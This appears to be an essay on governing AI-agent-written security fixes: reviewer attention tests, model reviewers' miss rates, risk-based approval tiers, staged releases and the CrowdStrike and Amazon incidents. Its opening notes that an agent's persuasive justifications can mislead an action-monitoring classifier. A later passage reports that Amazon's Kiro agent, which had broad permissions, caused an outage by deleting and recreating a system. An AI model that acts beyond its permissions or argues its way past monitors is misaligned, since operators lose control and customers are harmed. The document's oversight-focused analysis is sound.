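Some evidence supports hiding the agent's explanation from reviewers at first. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from the classifier that checks its actions, because a persuasive justification could lead to a wrong decision. When the company added those messages and the output of the agent's tools, the classifier became worse at recognising actions that went beyond the user's instructions. People may be influenced in the same way, since understanding a patch made participants in Iannone and colleagues' study much more likely to choose it.

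Asking reviewers to focus on security may help more than giving them a general checklist. *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches* (2022) cites a study of 150 developers in which this instruction raised the number who detected a vulnerability, while a checklist brought no significant further gain.

Small changes take less time to read, and Siddiq and colleagues found that maintainers accept them more often. This doesn't prove reviewers catch more faults in them, because small changes may contain fewer faults. A team can tell its agent to leave out reformatting and other unrelated edits. But the team shouldn't split one repair into parts that only work together, since someone might merge one part and assume the flaw is fixed.

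Choosing a reviewer who knows the code also makes sense. Biolo and colleagues' participants relied more on the assistant where they had little understanding of the system. In Yin and colleagues' study, developers new to the affected files wrote many of the incorrect fixes. Both findings concern people writing fixes, but a reviewer who doesn't know the system will probably have similar trouble. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a theory from practitioners' public comments, adds that superficial reviews can gradually erode the knowledge that later reviews depend on.

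An expert's judgement doesn't help if the review process loses it. At the same start-up, an engineer approved two agent-built pull requests on condition that the team first fixed a misleading figure. The platform recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged with the figure still unfixed. A reviewer who has a condition should request changes, which can block the merge, and approve only once the condition is met.

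### Planting faulty fixes to measure attention

A team can measure how attentive its reviewers are by occasionally adding a fix that it knows to be wrong. Anthropic used this method in a test of permission requests. The method might also make reviewers more careful, but Anthropic's test was not designed to examine that.

A flawed fix planted to test reviewers should contain the kind of mistake agents make. For instance, it could stop the original proof-of-concept exploit but leave a second route to the same flaw, as the incomplete path check in plexus-utils did. The team must make sure the planted fix can't be released, either by keeping it in a separate copy of the project or by having the pipeline block it whatever the reviewer decides. Reviewers should know that these tests happen, but not when to expect them.

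A few planted fixes give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If a group of reviewers catches eight out of ten, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is 49 to 94 per cent. With 40 out of 50, it narrows to 67 to 89 per cent. At 16 minutes each, those 50 reviews would take more than 13 hours, so a small team may have to collect results over several months.

The team should also count how many correct fixes the reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted fault. Some of the tests should come late in a long session, when Anthropic's testers did worst. If reviewers catch far fewer faults after their tenth fix of the day, the team has good reason to set a daily limit.

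### Using a second model as the first reader

Another model can review every fix before a person does, without fatigue, but it also misses a lot. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 agent-written patches for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because those patches failed stricter tests. The models could run their own tests, and each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort.

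| Model | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Some of these acceptances may have been reasonable, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original problem report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. The patches weren't security fixes, and the prompt told the models to treat security remarks as feedback rather than grounds for rejection. A prompt written for security review might produce better results. But the researchers cite another study in which a model judging deliberately deceptive security patches was right only 55.4 per cent of the time on average.

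Such misses are a reason to use a model alongside a person rather than in place of one. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a recent research roadmap that takes this approach.

Combining human and model review can still miss problems if the person sees the model's comments first. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) describes an experiment with 29 professional developers, in which those who started from an AI-written review concentrated on the places it mentioned and overlooked problems elsewhere. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* summarises what appears to be the same experiment. The AI reviews helped developers find a larger number of minor problems, but not of serious ones, and saved no time. A reviewer can partly avoid this narrowed focus by writing a sentence that states the root cause before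 opening the model's findings.

Unhelpful comments from AI tools are another problem. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 98 pull requests that only AI tools had reviewed and that maintainers had closed without merging. In 60 per cent of them, no more than 30 per cent of the comments were useful enough to act on.

A model reviewer can still help people decide which fixes to read first. Across all models and effort settings, the Claude reviewers rejected wrong patches in 41 per cent of reviews and correct ones in 9 per cent. If the same rates applied to the 1,000 fixes above, a model would flag 41 of the 100 faulty fixes and 77 of the 900 correct ones. People could read those 118 first, which would take about 32 hours. If they stopped there, they would save 235 hours but let 59 faulty fixes through.

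## Deciding which fixes need a person, and releasing them safely

A team with 1,000 fixes and 100 hours of reviewers' time has to decide which fixes a person will read. For each kind of fix, the team can estimate how much loss a review would prevent and how much time it would take. This works better than reviewing fixes in order of arrival, which gives a one-line bounds check as much attention as a change to the payment system.

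### When a review is worth its cost

Reviewing a fix before release pays when

q × p × L > c + d

- p is the chance that the fix is wrong even though it passed the automatic checks.
- L is the loss if a wrong fix goes live.
- q is the share of wrong fixes that a reviewer stops.
- c is the cost of the review.
- d is the expected cost of leaving the flaw open while the fix waits.

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents. "Wrong" includes a fix that works but that the organisation doesn't want, such as one that takes a public website offline. Tests do little to reduce that part of p.

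Two hypothetical fixes illustrate the calculation. The first rewrites how an online shop decides which customer may see which order. It has a 0.3 chance of being wrong, a mistake would cost $20,000, and a reviewer would stop half of such mistakes, so a review prevents an average loss of 0.5 × 0.3 × $20,000 = $3,000. The second adds a bounds check to an internal tool. It has a 0.02 chance of being wrong and a mistake would cost $500, so a review by the same reviewer prevents an average loss of $5.

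At $120 an hour, a 16-minute review costs $32. If nobody is attacking either flaw, d is close to zero. The shop should review the first fix, and would still gain even if the review took a full day and cost $960. Reviewing the second would cost about six times what it saves.

A p of 0.3 is plausible for a difficult flaw, given the failure rates on PatchBench, but nobody has measured p for routine fixes, and q is even less certain. This uncertainty often doesn't matter, because the two sides of the comparison are far apart. If the reviewer of the shop's fix stopped only 14 per cent of mistakes, a review would still prevent $840 of losses on average.

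A very large L can outweigh a very small p. If a fix has one chance in a thousand of causing a $10 million outage, a reviewer who stops half of such mistakes prevents an average loss of $5,000. Good test results alone therefore don't justify releasing a fix that reaches every customer at once.

### How an attack changes the answer

Now suppose attackers have started using the shop's flaw. Each day it stays open, there is a 5 per cent chance of a break-in that would cost $50,000, so the average loss is $2,500 a day. If the fix waits two days for a reviewer, d is about $5,000, which is now more than the review would save.

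Strictly, d should include only the protection that the fix would have provided. If all the wrong fixes leave the hole open, waiting costs 70 per cent of $5,000, or $3,500, which is still more than $3,000.

Instead of waiting two days for a review or skipping it, the shop could move the fix to the front of the queue and have someone read it within four hours. It could also block the known attack with a firewall rule while the fix waits for review. The last row of the table shows this option, assuming the rule cuts the daily chance of a break-in to 0.5 per cent.

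| Situation | Loss a review prevents | Cost of review and waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds check, no attacks | $5 | $32 | Apply automatically |
| Order fix, no attacks | $3,000 | $32 | Review first |
| Order fix under attack, two-day wait | $3,000 | $5,032 | Apply now, review afterwards |
| Order fix under attack, four-hour wait | $3,000 | $449 | Review first |
| Order fix under attack, two-day wait behind a firewall rule | $3,000 | $532 | Review first |

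An attack is therefore a reason to first shorten the wait for review or reduce the danger. When the team can do neither, it makes sense to apply a risky fix without review.

### The case for applying fixes automatically

Attackers often move faster than a review queue. The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 serious vulnerabilities that attackers began using in the third quarter of 2026. Exploitation started an average of three days after publication (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). In 34 of the 43 cases, the attacker needed neither a login nor any action by a user.

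Organisations usually take much longer to respond. Moody's, the credit-rating company, found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to use (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). The figure is from February 2026 and may be out of date. It also covers every cause of delay, including testing and installation, so automatic approval would remove only part of the delay.

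AI is shortening the time attackers need to exploit a known bug. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a newsletter article from the investment firm a16z, describes a campaign in which one person directed a few hundred AI agents at a print-management server. The agents wrote exploits for two bugs that had been public for four days, and they broke into the first victim less than four hours after starting. The security firm GreyNoise eventually counted 395 compromised organisations.

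Even secrecy gives less protection than it did. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a writer whose agents found an exploit before the public patch came out, working from only a rough idea of the flaw. Ezra and Zhang describe another case in which attacks on two PHP bugs began 12 hours before a fix existed, so even the fastest approval process could not have stopped the first attacks.

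Most flaws are never attacked, however. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 vulnerabilities added to VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4 per cent of the CVE records published in that period. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, roughly as many as in earlier years, although the number of new records had grown by 45 per cent in six months. They had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help.

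Garrity found a median of 80 days from publication to exploitation, far longer than Rapid7's average of three. VulnCheck's list is much broader and includes older flaws that attackers have only recently begun to exploit, which probably explains most of the difference. In both sources, a minority of flaws need a response within days, so a team that can recognise those flaws doesn't have to rush the rest.

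The US government has adopted this approach. On 10 June 2026, the cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies, in directive BOD 26-04, to fix the most dangerous flaws quickly and defer others. The directive sorts flaws by whether the affected system is exposed to the public, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. If a flaw rates highest on all four criteria, the agency must fix it within three days and check whether someone has already broken in.

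CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency CISA examined, only 1 per cent of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group. The agency could leave 60 per cent until its next system upgrade.

There is a stronger argument for applying fixes to these less urgent flaws automatically. Reviewing the bounds check costs money even when nobody is attacking, and it takes time away from fixes that need careful reading. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, so removing trivial requests from the queue might also help reviewers stay alert for serious ones.

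Security teams have long automated some simple responses. Simon's examples include quarantining infected devices and correcting basic firewall and encryption settings, and he suggests that teams start with non-critical systems. He also warns that automatic actions often miss the root cause, so the same problem returns. For instance, if an agent corrects a live server but not the infrastructure file that defines it, the next deployment may restore the unsafe setting.

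### Sorting fixes into three groups

Few teams can estimate p and L for every fix, but they can use proxies. L depends mostly on how easily someone can undo the fix and how much it can break. Test coverage and complexity help indicate p. A change to login, permissions, money or personal data tends to raise both p and L, because the right behaviour depends on business context and mistakes do more harm. An ongoing attack raises d.

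| Criterion | Apply automatically | One approver | Several approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing the fix | A tested command restores the old state within minutes | Undoing it takes planning or downtime | Some effects are permanent, such as deleted data |
| What it can break | One internal service | One service that customers use | Many services or customers at once |
| Tests | They cover the changed behaviour, including valid inputs close to the dangerous ones | They cover the code but not the changed behaviour | They don't run the affected code |
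| Complexity | A few lines at a confirmed root cause | Several functions or files | Several systems, or a disputed root cause |
| Login, permissions, money, personal data | Not involved | The fix changes nearby code but not the rules | The fix changes the rules |

A fix belongs in the strictest group indicated by any of the answers. If the scores were added up instead, low-risk answers could offset a high-risk one. For example, a one-line change with excellent tests might score well overall even though it deletes customers' records.

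By this rule, the bounds check for an internal tool can go through automatically if the team can quickly restore the previous version. The fix for PHP's range() function needs an approver because the older tests didn't cover mixed numbers and text. Making the website's storage bucket private is a one-line change that is easy to reverse, but it needs several approvers because it changes who may read the files. Raising the bcrypt cost also needs several approvers because it affects every login and leaves slow hashes that a rollback won't remove.

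Several approvers are most useful when they know different things. Two security engineers might both approve the bucket change and take the website offline.

Teams should take particular care that they can undo an agent's changes. In an early test by Yang and colleagues, agents based on GPT-4-era models failed more often at a cloud update that replaced a machine than at updates that left it running. Three of the four agents failed while trying to save an image of the old machine, the copy a team would need to restore it. Today's agents are much stronger, but a person should still confirm that a backup works before anyone deletes the original.

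Whether attackers are using the flaw determines how soon the review happens and whether the team needs temporary protection. The table omits this factor because it shouldn't lower the standard of review. BOD 26-04 sorts flaws by the danger of leaving them open, while the table sorts fixes by the danger of applying them. A team needs both because the urgency of a flaw doesn't determine how risky its fix is.

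No published study has tested where the exact boundaries should lie, so they are a matter of judgement. A team can start by releasing a narrow group of fixes automatically, then review a random sample of them after release. If all 150 fixes in a sample prove correct, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 2 per cent. One serious mistake would be a reason to find out which criterion should have excluded that fix.

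### Act, ask, wait or do nothing

In *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (July 2026), Dai, Yan and colleagues give an automatic repair system four options instead of the yes or no that approval systems usually offer. It can carry out a repair, pass the problem to a person, wait for more evidence or deliberately do nothing.

The system estimates three risks for each possible repair: how far its effects could spread, how likely a rollback is to fail, and how uncertain the prediction is. It measures uncertainty by training five models and comparing how much their predictions differ. If any one risk exceeds its limit, the system rejects the repair. Dai and colleagues compare restarting a database with clearing a cache. Both might have a 70 per cent chance of solving a problem, but a restart has far wider effects and is much harder to reverse.

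One test case involved a payment service that had lost part of its network connection. The standard instructions recommended a restart, which could have corrupted payments in progress and disrupted six other services. The system estimated the restart's irreversibility at 0.59, above the limit of 0.55, so it rejected the restart and drained the existing connections instead. The service recovered in 52 seconds.

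The researchers tested the method on a simulated train-booking site made of 41 services and introduced faults such as full memory and lost network packets. The table compares the method with a fixed list of instructions and with a version that used a constant threshold for deciding when to ask a person. A false repair is one that failed or made things worse.

| Method | Problems solved | False repairs | Passed to a person |
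|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Constant threshold | 77.9% | 12.4% | 43.8% |
| Full method | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

Much of the improvement over the fixed instructions could come from asking people for help, because problems that people solved also counted as successes. A fairer comparison adjusted the methods so that each passed about 34 per cent of decisions to people. The full method then made false repairs 11.4 per cent of the time, compared with 14.1 per cent for the constant threshold, which suggests that the full method chose better cases to pass on.

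The paper describes its safety limit, the permitted rate of false repairs, as "a hard operational requirement", but the measured rate was 11.2 per cent when the limit was 10 per cent and 7.8 per cent when it was 5 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that they can't offer a formal guarantee.

The system also referred a smaller share of decisions to staff when they were busy, only 2.8 per cent at a workload of 0.8 on the paper's scale. That may suit a server failure, where delay prolongs the outage. But for a security fix that changes permissions, a busy reviewer is a poor reason to skip review, and a temporary block would usually be safer.

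None of the faults were security flaws, and the system learned from operator decisions that a program had generated. The percentages therefore can't predict results for AI-written patches. The extra choices are still worth copying. An agent that can't reproduce a flaw should wait for evidence, and one whose fix conflicts with an accepted risk should leave the system alone and tell the person responsible.

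### What happened at Amazon

Sorting fixes by whether they need a person works only if an agent can't bypass the process. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, stopped working in one region. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused the 13-hour outage. The newspaper described it as one of at least two outages involving Amazon's AI tools, which reportedly had an operator's permissions and could make changes without mandatory peer review.

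Amazon denies that a second event affected AWS and blames the first on user error, specifically a role with the wrong permissions. It says the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change. But it then introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

A second dispute followed in March 2026, after failures on Amazon's shopping site. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a Financial Times report about an internal document that mentioned a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and linked some of them to AI-assisted changes. Junior and mid-level engineers would reportedly need a senior engineer's approval for such changes.

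Amazon says the report of new approval requirements is false. It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that one, according to Amazon, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

Amazon has confirmed the peer review that followed the December outage and denied the senior sign-off reported in March. As far as the published accounts show, neither incident involved a security fix, but Amazon's explanations still support limiting what a single change can affect. It blamed the December outage on excessive permissions and said its systems had let a user's error spread too far in the March incident. An agent with permission to edit only one service can't delete another, even if someone approves the deletion.

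### Releasing to a small group first

Even a well-reviewed fix can fail in ways nobody tested. A staged release limits the damage. The team sends the fix to a few machines or customers, watches what happens, and then expands the release in steps.

An expensive example is the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike released in July 2024, although it did not involve an AI-written fix. CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of an attack and regularly receives new detection rules. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, the company released two new rules for Windows computers, one of which caused crashes. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company withdrew the update 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent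 of all Windows machines.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the error got past several checks. The definition for this type of rule listed 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20. In tests and in the first rules released, the 21st value was a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never tried to read the missing input. One of the July rules required a particular 21st value, so the program tried to read that input, went past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows. An automatic validator had approved the rule because its checks were also based on 21 values being supplied.

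The company cited the success of four earlier rules of the same type as one reason for trusting the new ones. Those four rules had never used the faulty part, so their success was no evidence that it worked. A team that lets an agent apply a certain kind of fix automatically can make the same mistake if all the earlier fixes were easier than the next one.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main software in stages, starting with its own computers, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. Detection rules skipped both safeguards because they were configuration data and had to arrive quickly. If the July rules had gone first to 1 per cent of the affected machines, and someone had stopped the release there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

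The company has since started releasing detection rules to one group at a time, with a waiting period after each, and gives customers more control over when they receive updates. AI-written changes to settings need the same treatment as changes to code.

Releasing a fix to a small group first can miss a problem that affects few customers. If a fix breaks the service for one customer in 100, a random group of 50 has about a 60 per cent chance of containing none of them. For a group of 300, the chance falls to 5 per cent. A team can improve its odds of finding the problem by deliberately including customers with old client programs, large accounts or unusual configurations.

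The waiting period should include the conditions most likely to cause trouble. A password hash that needs more computation may seem harmless at night but overload the servers at nine in the morning. A change to invoicing may need to stay in the first group until the end of the month, unless the flaw is urgent.

Before the release starts, the team should decide which measurements will stop it. Suppose 2 per cent of logins normally fail. After a harmless fix, about 20 of the first 1,000 logins should fail, and chance alone would almost never produce more than 40 failures. The team could set the release system to stop automatically at 40. Other useful measurements include crashes, refused requests, response times and hourly cost.

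Staging leaves the machines in the last group vulnerable longest. When attackers are active, the team can shorten the waits and put exposed machines in an early group. Some changes can't be staged. For example, a storage bucket is either public or private for everyone, so the team has to compare allowed and refused requests before making the change.

### Undoing a fix and buying time

Withdrawing a bad update doesn't necessarily repair the machines that received it. When CrowdStrike withdrew its rule, computers that came online later were safe, but those that had already crashed needed further work. It took ten days for the number of Windows sensors online to return to about 99 per cent of its usual level. A team should therefore test its rollback on a machine that the fix has broken, as well as on a healthy one.

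Rolling back a security fix also reopens the vulnerability, possibly after attackers have learned where to look from the published patch. The rollback plan should include a temporary mitigation that the team can switch on at the same time, which might block a type of request, turn off a rarely used feature or restrict a service to the company's own network.

The same measures can protect a system while a person reviews the original fix. A narrow firewall rule is usually quicker to check and easier to remove than a change to the program, so an agent may be able to apply it automatically even when the fix needs approval. The rule can still block legitimate customers, so the team should decide beforehand which mitigations an agent may use. Each one should have an end date so that it doesn't become a permanent substitute for the repair.

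If no mitigation is available and attackers are already breaking in, one authorised person on call could approve an emergency release to a small group and leave the full review until afterwards. Permanent changes shouldn't take this route. Switching the service off for a few hours may do less harm than losing its data.

### Recording the decision

A useful record lets someone who wasn't involved work out what changed and why. It should identify the flaw and the exact version of the fix, and include the test results, the criterion that put the fix in its group, the release steps and instructions for undoing the fix. It should also name the approver and give their reason. For an automatic fix, the approver is the person who approved the rule the agent followed.

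For the order fix, the approver might write: "Approved for 5 per cent of customers. Shared family accounts tested. Stop if refused requests double." If family members later can't see each other's orders, that note will be much more useful than a name and a green tick.

Companies that handle payment cards already have to keep much of this information. Under the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), each change to a production system needs a reason and description, a documented security impact, documented approval by authorised parties, tests of its effect on security, and a procedure for recovering from failure (reproduced in WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.1*).

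The requirement doesn't specify whether a manager can approve a whole class of automatic fixes in advance. Stanford University's policy for card systems requires documented approval for each change that a reviewer samples. A company that wants a standing approval should ask its PCI assessor before an agent starts making changes. According to TechnologyAdvice, the standard also sets a 30-day limit for patching critical vulnerabilities, so the company can't leave serious fixes in the queue indefinitely.

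BOD 26-04 sets shorter deadlines, which federal civilian agencies must meet from 7 December 2026. It doesn't bind private companies directly, but law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), expects some of the directive's requirements to appear in government contracts and calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that authorises cloud services for government use, is making matching rules mandatory from the same date. A supplier with three days to fix a flaw needs to know beforehand who can approve the fix at a weekend.

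The EU's AI Act has a more general rule on human oversight, but it covers few of these tools. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, override their output and stop them. High-risk systems include some used in hiring, credit scoring, law enforcement and the safety of critical infrastructure.

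An agent that repairs ordinary business software would not normally be in that category, and according to the Act's introductory text, components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure. Article 14 can still matter when the software being repaired is high-risk. If an agent fixes a flaw in a hiring system by removing the screen where staff override the system's recommendations, the approver should reject the fix even if it eliminates the flaw.
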